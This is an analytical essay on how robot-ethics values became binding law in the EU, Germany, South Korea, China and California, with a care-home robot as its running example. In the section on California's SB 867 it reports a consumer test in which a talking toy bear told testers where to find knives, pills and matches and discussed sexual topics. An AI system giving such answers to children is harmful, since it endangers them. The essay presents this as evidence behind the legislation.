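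The UK-RAS white paper, which Winfield co-wrote, cites BS 8611 and recommends design reviews that include ethical risk assessment. The most direct testimony is a discouraging footnote in the same paper, which says that, in at least one author's experience, such reviews "rarely afford the space and time" for this kind of reflection. One person's experience from 2019 is weak evidence, though it fits what the engineers told Landuyt about qualities they can't measure. IEEE 7000 has a few published trials, but the people who reported them had helped develop the standard.

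Buyers could change this without new legislation. A care home could make a written assessment under BS 8611 a condition of purchase, specify the IEEE 7001 level it expects for residents, and publish what the makers submit. A health authority that buys for a hundred homes would be better placed to do this.

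## How European law took up the listed values

Buyers can write ethical conditions into a contract, but a maker who dislikes the conditions can sell to someone else. A law would bind every maker, and the European Parliament asked for one in its 2017 resolution. The EU never adopted a law specifically on robots, but over the next nine years it adopted provisions that affect them in laws on machinery, artificial intelligence, defective products and toys. It already had a law on personal data, which also affects robots.

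In June 2016 an expert study drew the European Parliament's attention to the risks of robotics for employment, privacy, safety and civil liability, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2017). Binding EU rules now cover robots in matters of privacy, safety and liability, but no comparable rules address the jobs that robots replace.

### What the Commission accepted and refused

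As a rule, only the European Commission can propose EU laws. EU Reporter noted that the Commission did not have to follow Parliament's recommendations but had to give reasons if it refused. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, had hinted at the Commission's answer in the debate the day before the vote. According to The Parliament Magazine, he told members that EU laws on machinery, product safety and personal data already applied to robots, and that the Commission was looking at whether they needed adjusting.

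The Commission formally replied on 16 May 2017. As summarised by the National Law Review, it saw no need for a robotics agency and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. It wanted to consider whether regulators needed a definition of a "smart robot". It was also evaluating its directives on machinery and on defective products, and both evaluations eventually led to new laws.

| What Parliament asked for in 2017 | What became of it |
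|---|---|
| A European agency for robotics and AI | Refused. The Commission's AI Office, set up in 2024, supervises some AI models and systems, but has no general task concerning robots |
| A register of advanced robots | Never created. The AI Act has a database for certain sensitive uses of AI, such as recruitment, but it does not list robots as such |
| Study of a legal status as "electronic persons" | Never proposed. In 2020 Parliament itself took the view that AI systems have no legal personality |
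| Study of compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | No EU scheme for robots. Victims rely on the general law of liability |
| A "black box" recording each robot's decisions | Partly adopted, for decisions that affect safety |
| Human control at all times | Partly adopted, as duties to make machines stoppable and correctable |
| Attention to emotional attachment | No provision. The nearest rules concern psychological stress |

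The proposals for a register, a fund and electronic personhood were linked. Under one arrangement that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to study, a registration number would have linked each robot to a fund. Anyone the robot injured could have looked up who paid into the fund and the limits of its liability. Makers and owners who contributed would have had limited liability in return. Kaja Kallas, who wrote the industry committee's opinion, objected in the debate that people cannot be active and empowered if all responsibility passes to robots or manufacturers.

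Dropping this scheme probably did little harm to the listed values, since it was mostly about who pays after an accident. The agency was a greater loss. Parliament wanted it to employ ethical as well as technical experts, monitor robots across all sectors and recommend rules. Without it, a data protection authority can examine the care-home robot's camera and a machinery inspector can check its wheels, but no European body is responsible for assessing how the robot affects the resident's life as a whole.

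### Stress, explanations and the Machinery Regulation

Despite Moedas's earlier confidence in existing law, a Commission report found in February 2020 that product safety law, including the Machinery Directive, had gaps for AI and robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, refers to that report and replaces the directive. It applies from 20 January 2027. The version first published gives 14 January, which the EU later corrected.

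The care-home robot is machinery because it has a motor and moving parts. The regulation does not cover a talking box with a camera because it has no moving parts. The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A company that sells the same robot to care homes and families might therefore argue that the regulation covers only the robots sold to care homes.

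Annex III of the regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements, which are binding design duties. The maker must first try to eliminate each hazard, then add protection against what remains, and only then warn users. For example, the maker cannot use a sticker telling residents to keep clear in place of making the robot slow down near them.

Most of Annex III concerns physical hazards such as crushing, cutting and electric shock, but section 1.1.6 covers ergonomics. Makers must reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" to the minimum possible, and adapt the controls to the people likely to use them. Where relevant, a machine that learns and works with some autonomy must also respond to people appropriately, in words or through gestures, facial expressions or movement. It must also tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in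 a way they can understand.

That comes close to several norms from the policy lists. A robot about to lift a resident's walking frame would tell her first, and one leaving to fetch a nurse would say why. Under the same section, makers must also avoid a work rate set by the machine and monitoring that demands long concentration. Both rules could help a night assistant who has to follow a robot's rounds or watch its alarms.

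The weak point in the regulation is that the duty to explain planned actions is owed only to "operators", whereas the duty to respond appropriately extends to "people". The regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. A nurse who sets the robot's schedule is clearly an operator, and a resident who orders it to bring her walking frame arguably is too. Her roommate, who only lies in bed while the robot drives past, is not, so she is owed no explanation.

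Section 1.3.7 helps the roommate more. It requires makers to adapt their precautions against dangerous contact, and against psychological stress from interaction, to people who share a space with a machine without working with it and to people who interact with one. It does not mention operators. The section therefore gives some protection to a resident startled by a silent robot in a corridor, even if nothing touches her, which the 2014 care-robot standard did not clearly do. But it is about moving parts, so it fits a robot that rushes at people better than one that upsets them by what it says.

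Neither section sets a limit or a test for stress. A maker could measure heart rates, ask residents or simply record its reasoning in its files. Under the regulation, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the maker has to come as close as possible. This flexibility is sensible for a new technology, but an inspector will find it hard to prove that a maker could have caused less stress.

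Emotional attachment is harder to fit under Annex III, which defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. A resident who enjoys the robot so much that she stops going to the lounge isn't under stress. If she became ill from isolation, one could call the robot's endless conversation a hazard, but the drafters gave no sign that they had such a case in mind.

Parliament wanted robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. The European Union adopted a narrower requirement. Autonomous machines that learn must be able to record data on how their safety software makes decisions, and the data must be kept for one year. Under the regulation, only a national authority may request the data, and only to check compliance. A daughter who wants to know why a robot knocked her mother over has no right to them under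 this rule. The regulation doesn't require a record of why a robot reported that someone refused a pill, because that decision doesn't concern machine safety.

The law has narrowed human control too. It must be possible at all times to correct such a machine to keep it safe, and its control system must not let it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine also needs a stop control, and usually an emergency stop. These duties protect people from danger, but they don't require a safe robot to leave the room when a resident tells it to, as Nevejans's rule on liberty would.

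### Who checks the robot

A maker shows that a robot meets Annex III through conformity assessment, which works like this for the care-home robot:

1. The maker lists the robot's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, identifies the hazards and estimates each risk.
2. It designs the robot to remove or reduce those risks, and records the reasoning and test results in a technical file.
3. It follows the assessment procedure for that kind of machine.
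4. It signs a declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility, and puts the CE marking on the robot.
5. It keeps the file for at least ten years in case an authority asks for it.

For most machines the maker does all of this alone. The European Union's justification is that the maker knows the design in detail. An outside testing organisation, called a notified body, must take part for only a few categories. One is machinery whose safety functions rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and there the notified body assesses only the machine-learning system. For example, it might examine how a robot learns to avoid people, while the maker alone decides whether residents find the robot's manner stressful.

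It is unclear which robots count as self-evolving. The regulation's preamble excludes software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. But many robots use a neural network that the maker trains in the factory and then freezes, so that it stops learning. Makers have an interest in calling such a network non-evolving, because they would then avoid assessment by a notified body.

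Harmonised standards make it easier for a maker to show that a machine meets legal requirements. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, checks the result, and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a machine built to the standard meets those legal requirements that the standard covers, a rule called the presumption of conformity. A maker may ignore the standard, but must then show in the technical file that another solution works equally well.

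A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law only on the points the standard covers. The National Law Review lists the 2014 standard for personal care robots among those that gave this presumption under the old directive. The limit matters for values because if a standard contains force tests but none for psychological stress, following it gives the maker no presumption on stress. In theory the maker then has to do extra work on stress, but in practice an inspector will find a finished force test much easier to judge than a page of general assurances.

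The Commission may write "common specifications" in place of a standard only if it has requested a standard and the request was refused, the deadline was missed or the text was unsuitable. It must also expect no suitable standard within a reasonable time. So the first numerical limit for acceptable stress, if there ever is one, will most likely come from a standards committee.

If a robot already on sale satisfies Annex III but endangers someone's health or safety, a member state must require the company to remove the danger, withdraw the robot or recall it. This is a valuable safeguard against poor standards, but it does not cover robots that humiliate people without endangering their health or safety.

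### Machinery moves out of most of the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest requirements to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU laws and needs an outside assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system can also be high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or recognising emotions.

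Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, makers must follow the Act's high-risk duties as well as the product law. For products in Section B, the Act mostly does not apply, and the product law is supposed to include its own version of the duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

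For AI in machinery that is high-risk under Article 6(1), only these parts of the AI Act now apply:

- Article 6(1) itself, which determines whether the system is high-risk.
- Article 60a, under which member states may allow tests in real conditions, such as a working care home, before a system is on the market.
- Articles 102 to 112, which amend other EU laws, set transitional rules and provide for reviews.

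Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, will apply once the Commission has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. It must do this through delegated acts, binding measures that let it amend parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028, and either Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block them.

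The restriction covers only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). Software that reads a resident's feelings from her face is high-risk under Article 6(2), so the AI Act's own duties should apply to it from 2 December 2027, even inside a machine. Robots that are medical devices remain in Section A. As the National Law Review points out, a robot that fetches things around the house is not a medical device, but a maker who claims a medical purpose for similar hardware could bring it under the stricter regime. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, a care robot that uses one may not be high-risk under Article 6(1), in which case the delegated acts would not apply to it either.

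### "Health and safety requirements"

The delegated acts must add "health and safety requirements" to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. But many of those rules are also meant to protect fundamental rights. The rules on training data, for example, require developers to look for biases that could endanger health, damage fundamental rights or lead to discrimination.

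A care-home robot's system for detecting people might be trained mostly on adults who walk unaided. If the robot then fails to see a wheelchair and hits it, the bias has caused an injury, and any health and safety requirement on training data should cover it. The robot might instead stop and wait so long whenever it meets a wheelchair that residents who use one always get their meals last. That treats disabled people worse without injuring anyone, and whether the maker must look for this kind of bias depends on how the Commission reads its instructions.

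There is a good argument for a wide reading. The European Union tells the Commission to take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include fundamental rights, and to ensure a consistent level of protection. A rule on training data that ignored discrimination would cover only part of what the original covers.

The structure of the law better supports the narrow reading. The Machinery Regulation's first article limits it to health and safety and, where relevant, property, domestic animals and the environment. It defines risk as involving injury or damage to health. A delegated act may change only non-essential elements of a law, and turning a safety law into a fundamental rights law looks like an essential change. A cautious Commission lawyer would probably advise copying the AI Act's procedures but leaving out the words "fundamental rights", in which case discrimination would matter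 only when it injured someone.

Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, however, makers may use those written for the AI Act and benefit from the presumption of conformity. Since the AI Act's requirements cover fundamental rights, a maker who followed such a standard in full might do more about discrimination than the later machinery standards would require.

### The case for the move, and the case against

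Manufacturers reasonably complain that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlap. Both laws require a risk assessment, a technical file and records, but not always the same ones. The Machinery Regulation requires data on safety decisions to be kept for one year, while the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. About 98% of companies in the sector are small or medium-sized, and few of them employ a specialist in both sets of rules. The European Union also acknowledges that late standards made the AI Act's burden heavier than expected. A single law, applied by inspectors who know machines, could protect people better than two laws that factory staff have not read.

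Consumer groups could answer that a milder remedy existed. The AI Act already let makers combine its risk assessment with the one required by product law. The 2026 regulation also lets the Commission switch off individual AI Act duties for products in Section A, but only where the product law already protects people equally well. Medical devices and toys therefore keep each duty until there is an equivalent. For machinery, however, the AI Act's duties have gone and their replacements are still to be written. The high-risk duties were not yet in force, so nobody lost existing protection, but anyone who wants fundamental rights in the new text now has to argue for them again.

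Trade unions have a more specific reason to object. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. That article no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery, and the delegated acts do not have to reflect it. This makes some sense, because the Machinery Regulation addresses the companies that make and sell machines rather than the employers who use them. Other labour law may still give staff a right to information, but care assistants who are to work beside a learning robot have lost the AI Act's specific requirement that their employer tell them beforehand.

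The objectors seem to have a stronger case against the method than against the aim. A single set of rules for machines is worth having, but the EU could have kept the AI Act's duties in place until the Machinery Regulation contained equivalents, as it did for other products. Manufacturers would still have ended up with a single set of rules.

### Manipulation and honesty

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act could apply to companion robots. A company may not sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

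This is the closest EU law comes to the norm against covert steering, but it adds a condition of significant harm. The robot with a disappointed voice makes residents feel guilty so that they take their tablets. If the tablets are good for them, significant harm is hard to show, and the voice is probably legal. Using the same voice to get a lonely man to spend his savings would be much more likely to be illegal. For philosophers who see autonomy as freedom from covert influence, people are wronged in both cases, whether or not they suffer any other harm.

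Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In a care home, this ban protects the care assistants but not the residents, for whom it is not a workplace. The robot may therefore infer a resident's emotions, subject to the high-risk duties and a duty to inform the resident.

Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. The British rules of 2010 and Parliament's Charter both contained this idea, which Article 50 makes binding almost unchanged. The exception will usually apply to a wheeled robot, but a resident with dementia may take the robot for a friend, so whether it is "obvious" should depend on the robot's intended users. The article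 does not prohibit the robot from telling the resident that it missed her.

Machinery's move to Section B creates some doubt about whether Articles 5 and 50 still apply to robots. If the robot's conversation software is a separate system with no safety function, it is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and both articles apply to it as before. But developers increasingly use one model to talk, plan and steer. If that model makes the whole robot a high-risk system under Article 6(1), then on a literal reading only the short list of articles above applies, and that list includes neither Article 5's bans nor Article 50's duty to inform. It would be absurd for the rules against deception to fall away because the same model also has a safety function. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, but the word "only" would make that difficult.

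### Privacy, compensation and toys

Privacy by design was already law when Parliament voted to request it. Article 25 of the GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applicable since 2018, requires data protection by design and by default. The organisation responsible must build safeguards into the way it handles data and, by default, use only the data needed for each purpose. A fall-detection robot that sends an alarm without a picture is therefore easier to justify under Article 25 than one that streams video to the nurses' office.

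The duty falls on the "controller", who decides why and how to use the data, which in the example is normally the care home. The maker becomes a controller only if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training its next robot. Otherwise the GDPR only encourages makers to design products that let their customers comply. A home that buys a robot without a lens shutter and films residents in the bathroom can therefore break the law, while the maker may have broken no rule by leaving the shutter out. The home's best protection is to refuse to buy such a robot. The 2026 regulation leaves these duties in place, so they apply whichever section of the AI Act covers machinery.

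The new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation after a defective product has harmed them. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Personal injury now includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A resident who develops an anxiety disorder because a robot keeps startling her could therefore claim, but feeling humiliated or lonely would not be enough without a diagnosis.

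The directive also makes the Machinery Regulation's vague words on stress more useful to claimants. If a claimant shows that a product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective. A resident's lawyer could argue that the maker ignored section 1.3.7. The maker could try to rebut the presumption, and the resident would still have to prove that the robot caused her illness. The presumption addresses part of the European Parliament's complaint in 2017 that victims had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them.

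Children get more explicit protection. The Toy Safety Regulation of 2025, which will apply from August 2030, requires that toys not endanger children's health, including their psychological and mental health. Makers must consider this in their safety assessment before they sell a toy. A talking teddy bear that makes a child anxious or dependent could fail on that ground. If a company sells the same bear for use with dementia patients, it isn't a toy, and the weaker provisions on stress apply instead. Many of the good reasons for giving children special protection, such as difficulty in telling a machine from a friend, also hold for people with dementia.

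### Values with a provision, and values without

The table matches the values on the policy lists with the EU provisions that come closest to them.

| Listed value | Binding provision | What the maker must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and physical health | Machinery Regulation, Annex III | Assess hazards and remove or reduce them | The maker; a notified body for self-evolving safety systems; market surveillance authorities |
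| Mental health | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, sections 1.1.6 and 1.3.7 | Limit psychological stress from the machine | The maker; market surveillance authorities |
| Children's mental health | Toy Safety Regulation, from August 2030 | Assess and prevent risks from toys | The maker; market surveillance authorities |
| Transparency | Machinery Regulation, Annex III, section 1.1.6 | Where relevant, have a learning robot explain its planned actions to operators | The maker; market surveillance authorities |
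| Autonomy | AI Act, Article 5 | Not sell AI that manipulates people in ways likely to cause significant harm | Market surveillance authorities |
| Honesty | AI Act, Article 50 | Let people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Market surveillance authorities |
| Privacy | GDPR, Article 25 | Nothing directly, unless it is itself a controller; the duty is the care home's | Data protection authorities |
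| Compensation for harm | Product Liability Directive | Pay for injury caused by a defect, including recognised psychological damage | Courts |
| Non-discrimination | Perhaps the delegated acts due by August 2028 | Depends on how the Commission words them | Not yet settled |
| Dignity | None of its own | – | – |
| Companionship and human contact | None | – | – |
| Jobs and the distribution of wealth | None | – | – |
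| Environment | None specific to care robots | Follow general rules, such as those on electronic waste | National environmental authorities |

The table includes the environment, which the Machinery Regulation mentions repeatedly. However, Annex III applies its environmental requirements only to machines for spreading pesticides. A care robot's battery and circuit boards fall under the same general waste law as a laptop's.

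Dignity appears in the reasons for EU laws more often than in the duties they impose. The EU cites it, along with autonomy and private life, to justify a new ban in Article 5 on AI that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban is due to start on 2 December 2026 and covers a system that turns a photograph of a resident into a fake nude. On its natural reading, it does not cover a robot that films her naked in the bathroom, because the camera records the image rather than generating it. For that she has to rely on data protection law. She has no comparable protection if the robot treats her like an object while feeding her, as long as it does so safely and stores no data.

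Jobs and wealth were unlikely to appear in any of these product laws, because the Machinery Regulation and the AI amendments rest on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which excludes tax and employees' rights. Human contact is missing because makers' duties under these laws concern only the robot, and a care home could use a faultless robot to leave a resident alone from Monday to Saturday. The EU has little say over how member states staff their care homes, so any legal minimum of human contact would have to come from national law.

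## Laws in Germany, South Korea, China and the United States

Some national and state legislatures have turned listed values into binding rules, usually for one kind of machine at a time. Germany did so for driverless vehicles, China for AI companions, and California for chatbots and toys. South Korea planned a charter for all robots except military ones and provided for it in a 2008 act, but the charter has never been binding.

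### Germany: choosing between collisions

Germany's transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving in 2016. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, headed the 14-member commission, which published 20 rules in June 2017. Traffic Technology Today reports that the cabinet then adopted a plan to put the results into practice. In 2021 parliament added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. The section lists what a driverless vehicle must be able to do before it may operate. The table compares it with the rules in the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

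| If a collision is unavoidable | Commission, 2017 | Section 1e, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| People or things | Human life comes first. The vehicle must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | The vehicle must consider the importance of what is at stake, and human life has the highest priority |
| One person or another | No distinction by personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution | If it must endanger one life or another, no further weighting by personal features |
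| Few people or many | No offsetting of victims against each other, though programming that generally reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable | No rule |
| Bystanders | Those who create the risks of traffic may not sacrifice people who have no part in them | No rule |

The statute is narrower than the commission's rules in two ways. Suppose a driverless shuttle must hit either a parked van or a cyclist, who would break an arm. The commission's rule clearly requires it to hit the van. Section 1e gives priority to life, but a broken arm falls under the general duty to consider what is at stake, though an engineer would surely choose the van anyway. The second gap is more troubling. The ban on weighing personal features covers only danger to life, so on a literal reading it doesn't apply when the shuttle must injure one of two pedestrians but will kill neither.

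Parliament also didn't address whether a vehicle may hit one person to spare five. The commission's answer was unclear, since it prohibited offsetting victims against one another but tolerated programming that reduces injuries overall. Section 1e doesn't prevent a manufacturer from taking the number of people into account, because that number is not a personal feature.

Parliament added a way to enforce the rules. A manufacturer must apply to the Federal Motor Transport Authority for an operating permit and show that the vehicle meets the requirements. The government's bill (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*) also confined driverless vehicles to defined operating areas, which need separate approval. The vehicle's keeper must arrange for a human supervisor who can switch the vehicle off remotely. A year later,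 the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's ordinance, *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), set out detailed rules on permits and operation.

The ban on weighing personal features is probably the clearest case of dignity becoming a design requirement, although section 1e does not use the word. The ban has a precedent in German constitutional law. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects. A manufacturer can comply with section 1e without a theory of dignity by leaving age and gender out of the software that chooses between collisions, and an inspector can check that it has. But the ban doesn't cover a vehicle that detects children or wheelchair users less reliably than other people, which could harm them more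 often without weighting anyone's features.

The 2021 law follows the commission less closely on privacy. The commission wanted drivers to decide whether to pass on their vehicle's data, according to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre. The law obliges the keeper of a driverless vehicle to store data, including the vehicle's position, and lets the Federal Motor Transport Authority collect them. The authority has a good reason to collect them, because it can't supervise vehicles without information about them. None of these rules applies to a robot driving inside a care home.

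### South Korea: a charter without a duty

The South Korean government began drafting a robot ethics charter in 2007, with a task force that included scientists, doctors and psychologists. Officials wanted to keep people in control of robots, prevent illegal uses, protect the data that robots collect, and make each robot identifiable and traceable. They left out military robots, although the country had just unveiled an armed sentry robot for its northern border.

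The Korean draft was short and very general. Manufacturers were to build robots that protect human dignity, and to take responsibility for recycling and data protection. Users were to respect robots as friends and not abuse or illegally modify them. This came close to requiring users to believe that a robot is their friend, a belief that Nevejans and the Sharkeys later treated as a danger.

South Korea's parliament passed the *Intelligent Robots Development and Distribution Promotion Act* in 2008. Article 18 lets the government enact a charter for people who develop, make and use robots, and the government's regular plans for the industry must cover how to carry it out. The article is still in the act, according to the table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute. The act's implementing decree (Ministry of Trade, Industry and Resources, 2024) still provides for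 a robot ethics advisory committee and has an article on the charter's content.

The government appears never to have formally issued the charter, and researchers were still proposing a revised text in 2018. Even an official charter would be soft law, because the act sets no penalty for ignoring it. The act's main purpose is to promote the industry, but one of its articles supports the supply of robots to socially disadvantaged people, which serves fair access more directly than anything in the draft charter.

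In 2023 parliament amended the same act to let delivery and patrol robots use pavements, provided that the robot has a safety certificate and its operator has insurance. The draft charter lacked this kind of enforcement, so no one holds companies to its concept of human dignity.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, imposes some binding duties. Companies must tell users in advance if a product or service relies on "high-impact" AI or on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. A care-home robot that uses a language model for conversation would fall under this rule. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the science ministry said it would not impose fines for at least a year.

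High-impact AI can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, such as health care, transport and hiring. Under Article 34 of the act, the responsibilities of companies that provide it include managing risks, protecting users and having people supervise the system (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025). Under Article 35 they should also try to assess its effects on basic rights. A robot that qualifies as a medical device could well be high-impact, but one that only keeps residents company probably isn't. The act also repeats the method of 2008 by allowing the government to publish principles of AI ethics that companies don't have to follow.

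### China: replacing social contact as a design goal

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. They covered AI companions, personalised virtual assistants and interactive chatbots, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026). One clause, which addressed human contact more directly than any EU product law does, prohibited providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence.

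The draft's more practical clauses required the service to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers had to help older users name an emergency contact, and could not offer them a service that imitates their relatives. Under that last rule, a modern version of Orpwood's flat for a man with dementia could not have replaced the recording of his daughter with an AI system that spoke to him as her, even if it helped him sleep.

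The regulator took comments until 25 January 2026. On 10 April, it published the final Measures with four other government bodies, including the ministries for industry and public security, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The Measures took effect on 15 July 2026. Providers that don't comply are liable, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, lists users' emotional dependence among the growing risks that form the background to the Measures.

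The wording about design goals is easy to evade because few companies write down that they want to replace their customers' friends. The care-home robot's maker may only want residents to enjoy talking to it, and some may stop going to the lounge as a result. The two-hour reminder would be easier for an inspector to check, but it does little for a resident who has nobody else to talk to.

Whether such rules cover a robot depends on how they define the products they regulate. The December draft applied to products and services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, pictures, sound or video. A robot that chats with a resident about her grandchildren fits that description. Paro, the robot seal, would fall outside it because it does not imitate a human being. The title of the final Measures refers to interaction services, so they apply more clearly to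 a company that runs its robot's conversations online than to one that sells a robot and has no further contact with the buyer.

### California's law on companion chatbots

American state laws on artificial companions mostly aim to protect children and prevent suicide. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require providers to tell users they are dealing with AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

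The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over repeated interactions. The law doesn't mention robots, but its wording suggests that it covers them. Its definition of AI includes systems that influence physical surroundings. It also exempts stand-alone voice-assistant devices if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response, which would be unnecessary if the law didn't cover physical devices.

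California law would therefore probably treat the care-home robot as a companion chatbot. The law exempts bots that a business uses only for its own operations, but this robot also keeps residents company. The law would not cover many of the robots that researchers have tested. For example, Paro doesn't talk, and people rather than software composed the replies that BOCCO emo spoke in Tokyo.

Even so, the law would give a care-home resident little protection. The operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a "reasonable person" would otherwise think it was human. A wheeled robot will rarely need this notice, as under the similar exception in the EU's AI Act, and California's test makes no allowance for a resident with dementia. The operator must also have a published procedure for suicidal users, which matters in a care home too. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for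 actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### What a robot may not tell a child

California went much further for children in September 2026, when the governor signed 13 bills on children's safety online. One of them, SB 1119, is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported the bill.

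The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) contains several norms from the debate about companion robots, in a form that a tester could check. From 1 July 2027, operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing the following with a child:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
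- asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going

In California, a child may by default use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these settings. This sets a time limit, at least for children, that Nevejans did not specify. The limit is a political compromise between parents' worries and the usefulness of the software, and no companion-robot trial has shown that harm begins after two hours.

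Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, though emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposed for users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no start date of its own, and Californian laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. The replacement duties begin six months later. Read literally, the law will require no such reminders in the first half of 2027.

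Another clause may unintentionally help adults. Every operator must either determine its users' ages or give all of them the protections meant for children. A care-robot company that didn't check ages would therefore have to stop its robot from telling an 85-year-old that it has feelings. If the company confirmed that she was an adult, this restriction would not apply.

### The ban on talking toys

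A third Californian law, SB 867, applies expressly to physical products. It prohibits making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot. The Assembly passed it by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026). It contains no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, and it expires on 1 January 2031. The ban had not yet taken effect when Belsky (2026) reported on it in early December in *When a toy becomes a friend*.

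*SB 867* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the evidence that persuaded legislators. A consumer group tested four talking toys, three of which used a version of ChatGPT. A teddy bear called Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, pills and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices at length. Some companies market such toys for three-year-olds, although OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT. A test of four toys can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that some manufacturers sold toys without adequate safeguards.

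The opponents' main complaint was that the definition of a toy was unclear, which the legislature partly addressed. A June version covered products for children under 18, while the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) covers physical products designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. Retailers also wanted to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy, but the final text contains no such condition.

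California will let a ten-year-old talk to a chatbot on a tablet for two hours a day, but it won't let anyone sell her a toy bear containing the same software. One can defend the difference, because a toy may be a small child's first contact with such a system, and she takes it to bed. Like EU toy law, the ban doesn't apply if a company sells the same bear to comfort people with dementia.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Talking care robot for adults | Talking toy for a young child |
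|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | In force | Probably covered | Covered |
| SB 867, California | Signed; due to start on 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Banned until 2031 |
| SB 1119, California | Signed; main duties start on 1 July 2027 | Age check, or children's protections for everyone | Covered, but SB 867 already bans its sale |
| AI Toy Safety Act, Maryland | Proposed in February 2026 | Not covered | Would be regulated, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation |

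The Maryland bill responds to a gap in federal law. Crowell & Moring's *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act* (2026) explains that the federal product safety agency considers psychological and emotional harm outside its authority. More state laws may follow, because legislators in 37 states introduced about 126 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

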